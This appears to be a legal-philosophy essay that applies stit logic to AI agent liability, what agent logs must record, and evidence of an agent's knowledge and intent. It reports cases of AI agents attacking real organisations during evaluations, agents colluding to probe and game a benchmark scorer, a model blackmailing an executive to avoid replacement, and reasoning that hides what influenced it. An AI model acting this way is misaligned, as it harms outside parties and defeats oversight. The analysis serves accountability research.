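| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | no | no | no | depends on knowledge |
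| Criminal user | yes | no | possibly, through negligence | depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | no | no | unlikely | depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | depends on intent | no | unlikely | depends on knowledge |
| Several agents | depends on intent | no | very unlikely | depends on knowledge |

Of the twenty combinations, he counts one with clear liability, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with none. Only eight entries are a plain "no", so the last two totals depend on how one sorts the three developers described as unlikely or very unlikely to be liable. Five of those eight entries are for the AI agent itself, which current law can't hold liable in any scenario.

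The count also treats each party separately, so a "no" for one party leaves no gap if another party in the same row is liable, as the criminal user is. The clearest gap is in the first row, when the hired people know nothing. Even there, the developer escapes liability only because Krook assumes that it did not foresee the misbehaviour. He describes an Alibaba agent that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, without anyone asking it to. The more such cases developers know about, the harder it is for them to claim that they could not have foreseen the next one.

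Some gaps in liability may be acceptable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, aims to help identify where reform is most needed. According to Huq's survey of AI and criminal liability, the paper's view is that gaps are not unique to AI and do not justify reform by themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a robot injures a child despite extensive precautions. The developer may not be negligent even if the injury was foreseeable, just as people are not liable for every accident they could have foreseen. In another, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape criminal liability if nobody can establish the required knowledge or recklessness. The second gap seems harder to accept, because a company could benefit from employees not checking its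 system's statements to investors.

Gervais and Nay would close such gaps by treating some AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attributing it to the people behind the system. They propose that courts weigh five factors:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning how far the system chose its own means without human control
- goal persistence, or whether it kept adapting to obstacles in pursuit of an objective
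- inducement of reliance, or whether its design predictably leads people to trust it
- opacity, or whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- deployment context, such as work in healthcare or with children

Only the first two factors resemble evidence of what the agent was aiming at. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which agents met repeated failures, and report that none drifted from its goal. Similar persistence by agent a would support I_a f but would not show I_a s. The other three factors concern the system's design, the available evidence and the people at risk, so they have no bearing on whether a wanted the snapshots gone. A court that applied all five could treat the loss as intentional even if a only wanted the space.

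Gervais and Nay accept this kind of mismatch because they regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not as a description of a mind. The same conduct could count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. Developers would then be responsible for training and objectives, deployers for safeguards and access, integrators for how they built the system into a workflow, and users for relying on it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a behavioural profile that is closer to the stit operators: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Purpose corresponds roughly to I_a and foresight to K_a.

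The five factors are a proposal, and a law firm's commentary on Mondaq notes that they are not yet part of any recognised legal test. Civil law already deals with some of these cases without them. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, thinks English law can resolve most AI liability disputes. The group's 2026 statement, which is not law, covers only non-deliberate harms under private law. The group concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

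According to the Mondaq commentary, a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. So p could not escape a claim for the lost snapshots by arguing that a deleted the volume on its own initiative. But p could still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, and would need records of a's tests and permissions to support that argument.

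## From an action log to a model that can be checked

An action log records, in order, what an AI agent received, produced and did through its tools. It covers only the history that happened, but evaluating the operators requires comparing that history with others. Whether [a]s is true depends on what else could have followed the deletion, and whether K_a[a]s is true depends on what else could have been true when agent a chose the deletion. To judge agent a from its log, an investigator must be able to reconstruct those other histories.

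### What the log has to contain

The truth condition of each operator determines what the log needs.

| Question | Operator | What the truth condition compares | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a bring φ about? | [a]φ, [a]ᵈφ | the histories inside a's choice, and at least one outside it | each command, the tools and permissions open to a at that step, and a restorable state of the environment |
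| Did a know? | K_a[a]φ | all situations in which a would have had the same inputs | the exact text in the language model's context at that step, and what had dropped out of it |
| Did a breach a duty? | V | choices that break a rule and choices that don't | the instructions and rules then in force, and which of them had reached a |
| How large was the risk? | Pr(φ) ≥ x, [a≥c]φ | the likelihood of φ under each choice | the estimates then available to a and to a careful operator |
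| What was a after? | I_aφ | the situations that would fulfil a's intention | goals, plans and the options that a rejected |
| Who else took part? | [a,b]φ | combinations of several agents' choices | the origin of every message, and the order of events across programs |

Permissions need a timestamp because they change. If the operator withdrew a's right to delete log files five minutes before m, then L was not open, and a can't have passed over a harmless option. An investigator also has to be able to restore the state of the environment to find out what L or W would have led to.

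The context of a language model is the text it processes to produce its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier commands. The context has a maximum length, so in a long run the software around the model drops or summarises older text. The model's trained parameters stay the same throughout the run, so a's state at one step differs from its state at the next only in the context. A file of notes that a could reopen counts here as part of the environment, like the volume, until a loads it.

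To assess duties, the log must record both which rules existed and which of them a had received, because only some versions of the duty excuse an agent that never received the rule. To assess risk, it must preserve the estimates as they stood at the time. A timetable that someone corrected after the failed restore job makes the danger look more obvious than it was.

Goals and rejected options are the hardest items to record, since a program may never write them down. A sentence such as "deleting old logs would also work but takes longer" would be useful evidence that a had considered L, though such text may not reflect how a chose. The origin of messages matters because everything reaches a language model as text. An instruction to delete the volume could come from the operator, from an orchestrating agent or from a file that a opened, and in each case it traces back to a different person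 or program.

### Two logs that differ in one line

The following two logs end with the same deletion, but only the first contains a read of the volume's contents, 29 seconds earlier.

| Time | Entry | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:13:40 | the operator tells a to free 200 GB | yes | yes |
| 02:13:51 | a lists the volumes; the result includes "vol-7, 212 GB, snap-tmp" | yes | yes |
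| 02:14:02 | a reads the contents of vol-7; the result is a list of daily snapshots | yes | no |
| 02:14:31 | a deletes vol-7 | yes | yes |

In the second log, a's context at the time of the deletion contains only the instruction and the list of volumes. The label "snap-tmp" could refer to snapshots or to temporary files left over from making them. So a would have had the same text at m′, where the volume holds only temporary files. This is the uninformed case, so K_a[a]s is false.

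In the first log, the read at 02:14:02 would have returned a different list at m′. This rules out m′, as in the informed case, so K_a[a]s is true.

However, another program could have moved the snapshots to a different volume during those 29 seconds. The text in a's context would have been the same, so on a strict reading K_a[a]s is false after all. An investigator can leave this possibility out of the model if nothing on the servers moves snapshots at night, or can use practical certainty instead of knowledge.

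Suppose the list of snapshots was very long, and at 02:14:20 the software around the language model replaced it with the note "old result removed". The line for 02:14:02 is still in the log. But at m′ the software would have replaced a list of temporary files with the same note, so a can no longer tell m from m′.

| Run | Pairs that a cannot tell apart at 02:14:31 | [a]s | K_a[a]s |
|---|---|---|---|
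| a reads the contents, and the text stays in its context | m/DR, m/DN | true | true |
| a never reads the contents | m/DR, m/DN, m′/DR′, m′/DN′ | true | false |
| a reads the contents, but the text leaves its context | m/DR, m/DN, m′/DR′, m′/DN′ | true | false |

In the last row, K_a[a]s would still be true if some trace of the contents had survived, such as a summary reading "vol-7: 30 daily snapshots" or a remark agent a wrote after the read. An investigator with only a list of events can't tell the first row from the last. The log must therefore include either the language model's input at every step or the exact rules the software uses to assemble that input, so that someone can recompute it.

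The last run violates perfect recall, the assumption that agents never lose information. Gladyshev and colleagues make this assumption optional, so their logic can represent such a run. But the lost text may not excuse the people behind agent a. Someone chose the rule for dropping text, and a company that knew about the rule could have made agent a reread a volume immediately before deleting it.

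### Moments and choices

To build a model from a log, an investigator first divides the run into moments. One moment per command is usually enough. Each token (a small piece of text) that the language model produces could also be treated as a choice, but nothing changes on the servers until agent a sends a command. Commands that only read also get a moment, since a could have deleted the volume instead of reading it.

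The moment of choice is when the language model finishes writing the command, not when the server carries it out. Suppose agent a sends a single script that lists the contents of vol-7 and then deletes the volume. The server's records show a read a fraction of a second before the deletion, but a receives the list only after the volume is gone. It chose both steps without having seen the contents, so K_a[a]s is false, though an investigator who relied on the server's times would judge it true.

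We can answer questions about a single step without modelling the whole run. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) uses models with just one moment of choice, which is enough for stit logics that have no operators for time. To represent knowledge, we add the moments that agent a cannot tell apart from m. Questions about earlier steps need a longer model. In Gladyshev and colleagues' logic, we can nest the operator Y to ask whether agent a could have prevented the loss two or ten steps earlier. The logic cannot express "at some earlier step", so for a run of several hundred commands we have to check each number of steps separately.

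Next, the investigator lists a's choices at each moment. A command line accepts infinitely many inputs, but we can treat commands with the same effects as one choice, which here leaves D, L and W.

It is less obvious how to treat actions that the agent would hardly ever take. Suppose that, given the same context 10,000 times, a would delete the volume 9,999 times and ask the operator once. If we leave out the rare action, a has only one choice, so the loss of the snapshots was already settled and [a]ᵈs is false. An agent could then avoid responsibility for a destructive action by taking it almost every time. As with deterministic programs, it is better to include every command that the system would have accepted among the agent's choices, and to represent its rarity with a probability. That probability still matters to p, the company that runs a, because even a rare deletion becomes likely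 over enough runs.

This rule also includes options that agent a had no way of finding, such as an obscure command for compressing the disk. Including them is harmless as long as we remember that such a command gives agent a the causal ability to free space, but not the epistemic ability.

### Replaying what the agent did not do

The model must also include the outcomes of the choices that a didn't make. To find them, the investigator restores an isolated copy of the environment to its state at m, issues a different command and observes the result. The copy must be isolated because repeating the deletion on the live system could do more damage. Each replay must also fix what the scheduler does, so replaying L with a restore job gives the history LR, and replaying it without one gives LN.

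Replays can disprove a guarantee more easily than they can establish one. If the snapshots survive the deletion in a single faithful replay, [a]s is false. But if all 300 replays end with the snapshots lost, the command could still fail almost 1% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Replays alone support only practical certainty, so anyone who claims that agent a guaranteed the loss also has to explain how the delete command works.

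Replaying the *agent* means giving the same language model the same context many times to estimate how often a would have chosen L. This requires the exact version of the model and its settings, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time anybody investigates. Neither kind of replay can show what a human operator would have answered if a had asked, so the outcome of W remains partly a guess.

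Records of ordinary runs are a poor substitute for replays. If agent a deleted a volume in each of a thousand runs, those runs don't show what would have happened if it had deleted logs instead.

### Finding the situations the agent could not tell apart

Finally, the investigator groups the situations that a could not tell apart, again with the help of replay. The investigator changes something that a had no direct access to, such as the contents of the volume, and reruns a's earlier commands. If they return the same texts that were in a's context, the changed situation belongs in the group. With temporary files on the volume, the list of volumes stays the same, so m′ belongs in the group for the second log. It does not belong in the group for the first log, because the read at 02:14:02 returns something different.

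Someone still has to think of the situations to test. Overlooking one makes agent a seem better informed than it was, because K_a[a]s is easier to satisfy when there are fewer situations to check.

The model for the second log now has two moments with six histories each. To evaluate K_a[a]s at m/DR, a program only has to check the four pairs in the group.

### Checking one model and searching through all of them

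A computer can do this check almost instantly. The task is called *model checking*, and it only involves determining whether a formula is true at a given point in a given model. Some other questions about stit logic are extremely hard or impossible to compute, and these concern all stit models at once. A formula is valid if it is true in every model and satisfiable if it is true somewhere in at least one, so φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable. Whether a reckless duty always implies a strict one is a question of validity, and whether agent a could obey all its rules at once is a question of satisfiability.

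| Task | Logic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | individual stit, one agent | NP-complete |
| Satisfiability | individual stit, two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Satisfiability | group stit, more than three agents | undecidable |
| Satisfiability | Gladyshev and colleagues' logic of risk | decidable |
| Model checking | Gladyshev and colleagues' logic of risk | polynomial time |

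Balbiani and colleagues proved the first two results. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but all known methods of finding one can take exponentially long. Even checking a proposed solution to a NEXPTIME-complete problem can take exponentially many steps. No program can solve every case of an undecidable problem.

*Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) cites earlier work for the result on groups. With group operators, a formula can hold every agent's choice fixed except one, and so describe movement along each side of a many-dimensional grid. This makes the logic much more expressive. Some of its formulas are true only in infinite models, so a search through the finite ones may never end. The problem becomes manageable if the number of actions per agent is limited, because this version can be embedded in a logic where every satisfiable formula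 has a finite model. Any model an investigator builds from a log has such a limit.

Searching through all models is more useful before deployment, when an operator wants to know whether a set of rules contains a contradiction. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives a procedure for answering such questions in stit logics with obligations and several agents. The procedure looks for a proof and checks for loops so that the search always ends.

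In Gladyshev and colleagues' logic, model checking takes time at most proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The program evaluates the formula from the inside out. We can evaluate K_a[a]s the same way, by marking where s is true, then where [a]s is true, then where K_a[a]s is true.

The model can become enormous. If a has three choices at every step and the scheduler has two, there are six histories after one step and over 60 million after ten. A full model of a run with several hundred commands is infeasible. In practice an investigator would expand only the few steps around the deletion and would have to justify leaving out the rest.

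### Checking the obligations of trained agents

Merging situations that differ only in how the agent reached them also keeps a model small. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) use such models to check agents that learn from numerical rewards. They unroll an agent's Markov decision process into a stit tree in which each visit to a state is a moment, each action is a choice and each complete run is a history. A history's value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

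The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route. That route almost always passes over a children's playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid with a probability of at least 75%.

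In this logic, an agent ought to see to φ if φ is true on every history that its optimal policies allow, where a policy determines which action to take in each situation. The check assumes a single optimal policy, breaking any ties, and has three steps:

1. Compute the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Remove every action that this policy does not take.
3. Use Storm, an existing program for checking probabilistic models, to test φ on what remains.

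Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the method on a much larger model of cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The model came from recorded runs of a policy that chose actions at random, so the records also covered actions that a trained agent would avoid. It had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over 3 million transitions.

They tested 20 formulas on this model and published times for seven. On an ordinary laptop processor, it took 47 to 63 seconds to check whether the agent had some policy that would ensure the formula, and 21 to 25 seconds to check whether the agent was obligated to ensure it. The second check is probably faster because removing the unused actions leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions.

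They also developed an algorithm that adjusts a policy until it satisfies an obligation. The most successful version kept the drone's probability of avoiding the playground near 75% and reduced its expected reward from 142 to about 120.

These obligations come from the agent's own rewards, which limits what the check can establish. The original drone has no obligation to avoid the playground, because its optimal policy is to fly over it. The designers can learn from this result that the rewards don't match their rule, but not whether the drone has broken it. Similarly, an agent that earned points only for free space would have no obligation to keep the snapshots, whatever the operator had told it.

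The logic also has no operator for knowledge, and merging states can remove the information needed to add one. Suppose two runs leave the disk in the same state, but agent a read the volume in only one of them. If the model merges the two resulting states, it can no longer represent the difference in what a knew. Preventing this requires each state to include a's whole context, and then hardly any states are similar enough to merge.

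Another of their experiments suggests that the log should also record the commands that the system refused. A filter prevented an agent from taking any forbidden action while it was learning. For some initial guesses about the rewards, the policy it learned would have met its obligation less than 20% of the time on average if the filter had been removed. A log of completed actions would not have revealed this, because it would have shown no forbidden actions.

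### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. An agent that frees disk space for an ordinary company would probably not qualify, though one that screens job applicants usually would.

The main requirement on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support later monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

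The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention a language model's context, the options the model had, or protection against later changes to the log. A provider could therefore argue that its log complies even if the log is useless for evaluating K_a[a]s.

Article 19 requires providers to keep their logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 requires the same of deployers, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls, and other laws can change the period, especially data protection law. Six months may be too short for a case like the lost snapshots, since a company might not miss old payroll data until it prepares its annual accounts.

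None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

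The same regulation allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order operators it supervises to keep all the data it needs to assess compliance. Such an order could preserve a's inputs, but only if someone had already recorded them.

### What current software records

Companies already collect telemetry, which is data about how their software behaves. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for it and is developing some for AI. The basic unit is a span, which describes one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model that produces a response or requests the use of a tool. Separate conventions cover agents, and according to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, they include operations such as executing a tool and planning.

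The formats can record much of what K_a requires. A forum post titled *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* gives the standard fields for input messages, output messages and tool definitions. However, TrueFoundry and OpenObserve both describe recording message content as opt-in. Unless p had switched it on, its records might show that a called the language model just before the deletion and how many tokens the call used, but not the text.

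| Needed for | AI Act, Article 12 | OpenTelemetry's formats for AI |
|---|---|---|
| [a]: options and environment | no specific fields | tool definitions and tool calls, but no restorable environment |
| K_a: the context | no specific fields | input messages, if content capture is on |
| V: the rules in force | no specific fields | only rules that appear in the captured messages |
| Pr: estimates of risk | events relevant to identifying risks, but no estimates | only estimates that appear in the captured messages |
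| I_a: goals and rejected options | no specific fields | output messages and planning steps, as far as the agent writes them out |
| [a,b]: origin of messages | no specific fields | links between the spans of different programs |

Greptime (2026) reported in May that these formats were also still in development, with no public timeline for a stable version, and that field names and structures could change. According to a complaint in the forum post, a toolkit from the company Vercel stores the same information under its own names. Such differences make it harder to combine records when several vendors' programs contribute to one failure.

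### Storage, privacy and tampering

A log of every input repeats most of its text from one step to the next. If a's context holds 100,000 tokens at roughly four bytes each, one copy takes 0.4 MB and a run of 300 steps takes 120 MB. Storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces were present at each step could reduce the total to a few megabytes.

Copies of the environment are much larger, since vol-7 alone holds 212 GB. One compromise is to copy it only before commands that nobody can undo. This would also have prevented the harm in the example, because the operator could have restored the snapshots from the copy.

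Privacy is a more serious obstacle. If agent a opens payroll files while looking for space, its context contains people's names and salaries, and so does any full log. The amended AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force for such records. Blacking out personal details helps, but it can remove the text that shows what a knew.

A partial solution is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each text, which is a short code calculated from it. Two different texts almost never have the same fingerprint. For K_a, an investigator only needs to know whether a's inputs would have been the same in another situation, so they can recreate that situation, run a's commands again and compare the fingerprints. This works only if the commands return exactly the same text each time. The fingerprints must also be calculated with a secret key, or outsiders could work out short texts by guessing. Fingerprints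 don't help establish intention, because evidence of a's goals depends on the texts' content.

Protection against tampering matters because someone could make a knowing deletion look like an unknowing one by removing the single line for 02:14:02 from the log. A company facing a claim might have a motive to remove that line, or to insert one like it to shift the blame to the developer.

Each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, which makes such changes detectable. If someone removes the read, the fingerprint stored with the deletion no longer matches the entry before it, which is now the listing of the volumes. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

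This method cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, or entries that were false when they were written. A program outside a's control should therefore write the log and keep it where a has no permission to delete anything. Otherwise even option L may be harmful, because the old log files that a deletes could include the record of its own actions.

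## Evidence of what an AI agent knew and aimed at

In the first of the two logs, agent a received a list of daily snapshots 29 seconds before it deleted the volume, so K_a[a]s is true. But K_a covers only the information in a's inputs. Someone who says that a *knew* what it was destroying usually means that a took in that information and could act on it. A language model can have a fact in its context and still write exactly what it would have written without that fact. Aims are harder to establish, because they may not appear in the log.

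### Whether a language model knows or intends anything

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. This functional reading does not require an agent to be conscious. It counts a as knowing that the volume holds snapshots if that information guides what a does in many situations. For example, a would copy the snapshots first if the operator had asked it to protect backups, and it would answer correctly if someone asked what the volume held. Likewise, a intends to free space if it tries another command when the first fails and stops once 200 GB are free.

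The main objection is that a language model may have no stable state for these words to describe. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model answers each question consistently, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of which fit the earlier answers. So it never had a particular object in mind. In the same way, the agent *a* might explain the deletion differently each time someone asks, and perhaps none of the explanations describes anything that was true of it at *m*.

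This objection is strongest for states that the model never writes down. If the model writes down an object at the start of the game, its later answers can depend on that note. AI agents often write plans before they act, and we can place the moment of choice after the plan. Placing it there also makes it easier to meet the rule in Ramírez Abarca's logic that the same inputs always come with the same intentions. Repeated runs that start before agent a writes its plan may produce different plans, but once the plan is written, it is one of the inputs.

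Experiments are needed to determine whether the plan then governs the action. The functional reading is more useful here because it makes claims about knowledge and intention testable. An operator can use it to decide whether agent a needs better information or different training, without settling whether the agent has a mind.

### What the agent wrote before it acted

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or issue a command. If agent a writes "these are daily snapshots, but I need the space" and then deletes the volume, that is evidence for K_a[a]s, for awareness of the loss, and for I_a f. If a writes nothing about the snapshots, we can conclude much less.

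In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned points for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

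Both named models are now old, so their rates may not apply to current agents. But suppose that when agent a uses a fact, it mentions the fact 25% of the time, and that it never claims to have used a fact it hasn't. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a used the list of snapshots, finding no mention of the list should lower that estimate only to about 43%.

The omission rate should also depend on the task. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but an agent carrying out a complicated plan over several days has to write much of it down. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about long operations than about a single quick deletion.

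### What the model's activations contain

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise something from these activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on scenarios such as one in which the model hides insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

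One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the probe catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million responses, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

A deception probe also doesn't directly settle either of our questions, because if it fires while a reports to the operator, a may be hiding a deliberate deletion or an accident. For K_a[a]s, we would want a probe for "this volume holds snapshots". A positive result would be evidence that the model had taken in the list, which the log alone can't establish, but it would not show that the deletion depended on the list. To test that, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the model still issued the command.

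### Running the step again with one fact changed

Chen and colleagues could tell that a hint had influenced a model because they also ran the question without the hint. An investigator can test an agent the same way by changing one fact in its context, running the step perhaps 100 times with each version, and comparing how often the agent deletes the volume.

| Change to a's context | If a deletes the volume less often | If a deletes it just as often |
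|---|---|---|
| Snapshots are marked as the only copies | a uses information about what it would destroy | a ignored the information, or used it and didn't care |
| Volume holds temporary files, not snapshots | the loss of the snapshots was part of the attraction, which supports I_a s | the loss was probably not what a was after |
| Deleting the volume would free no space | supports I_a f | a was probably after something else |

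The first row shows why a null result is hard to interpret. An agent that never took in the label would behave the same as one that took it in but didn't care. Asking each agent what the volume held could help distinguish them, but a correct answer shows only that the model can use the information when asked.

The rerun must also be convincing, because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. These figures suggest that the model's belief affected its behaviour, but they don't prove it. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote instead of changing a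 fact, so something else may have affected both its remarks and its behaviour.

### What Anthropic's models took to be real

The question of what is real came up outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In each case, the model's task was to find a piece of secret information, called a flag, in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

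Let e mean that an attack reaches a real organisation outside the exercise, and let V mean that this breaks a rule against attacking outsiders without permission. The strict knowledge operator K_a is unhelpful here because a good enough simulation would send a model the same text as the real internet, so no model could know in this sense that its target was real. Anthropic makes a milder version of this point, that evaluations commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the exercise. So we have to ask instead whether each model was practically certain.

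Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Much like the agent that never received the retention policy, it then knew what it was doing but not that a rule forbade it. Anthropic gives the same explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but describes such reasoning in only two of these four, so it is unclear why the model continued in the other two.

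According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, no prompt stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look. The model would therefore not have learned from its instructions that it was breaking a rule, and any knowledge of V had to come from what it already understood about attacking outsiders.

Claude Mythos 5 evidently had such an understanding. Before publishing a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." In our notation, this supports K_a([a]e → [a]V). But the model then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities securing its connections, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged.

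The model thus had evidence in its context that the internet was real, and drew the opposite conclusion from it. Whether this resembles recklessness or negligence depends on how much doubt remained. If Mythos 5 still thought there was a substantial chance that the registry was real, it consciously took a risk. If it was sincerely almost certain that it was in a simulation, its conduct is closer to negligence. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that the exercise had ended, which is the kind of comparison a negligence test requires. The published quotations don't show how confident the model was.

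The third model, an internal research model, also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that the system it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the system was real, and stopped. This resembles a controlled experiment, because the task stayed the same and only the model's view of the target changed. It is good evidence against I_a e, although it comes from a single run and the model had already done the harm.

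| Model | Practically certain of e? | Practically certain of V? | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | eventually, in all four runs | apparently not in two runs | why it continued in the other two |
| Mythos 5 | no, after considering the possibility | no, but it knew that a real attack would be wrong | how much doubt remained |
| Internal research model | only late in the run | unclear, but it stopped on its own | whether it would stop reliably |

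Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from comparing the three models, since they faced different scenarios. The newest model behaved best, but it may also have encountered the clearest evidence.

### What the agents at OpenAI knew

A larger incident began at OpenAI in early July, when the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must capture a flag by exploiting a specified software weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what they wrote while doing so. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing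 about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning.

Unlike Anthropic's prompts, the instructions here limited an agent to the specified weakness and said it would fail if it used another method. Agents also wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. For these agents, the transcripts support both K_a[a]e and K_a[a]V, with the usual allowance for practical certainty.

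Early reports had suggested otherwise. In late July, Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's analysis, wrote that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both observations could be accurate, since an agent that knows it is breaking a rule can still be careful. The victim's records of an attack also contain only the attacker's commands, not its reasoning.

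Some agents also acted on what they wrote about the rules. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons, though it kept using the access it had. A third asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. On the functional reading, such cases are better evidence of knowledge than a remark alone, because the agents' understanding of the rule changed what they did.

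These cases were rare, however, and METR found that ethical concerns seldom limited the agents. METR searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six examples, but none of those agents followed through. One agent that saw exposed passwords decided that reporting them was not its task.

The evidence is weaker for the group as a whole. METR ran an AI classifier over 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. It found strong evidence that they often said so, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. Many of the 700 therefore probably knew, but judging any particular agent still requires reading its transcript.

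### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR describe the purpose of the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might host. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

METR bases its reading partly on what the agents could already do. They had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving their tasks, so stealing a list of answers would have gained them little. But they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They needed to know how this check worked to get around it.

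The agents believed that the scorer would check their methods, and therefore intended to find out how it would do so. This belief was false. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. K_a can't represent a false belief, so we need the belief operator B_a alongside I_a to explain the agents' purpose.

METR also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several.

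| Motive found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

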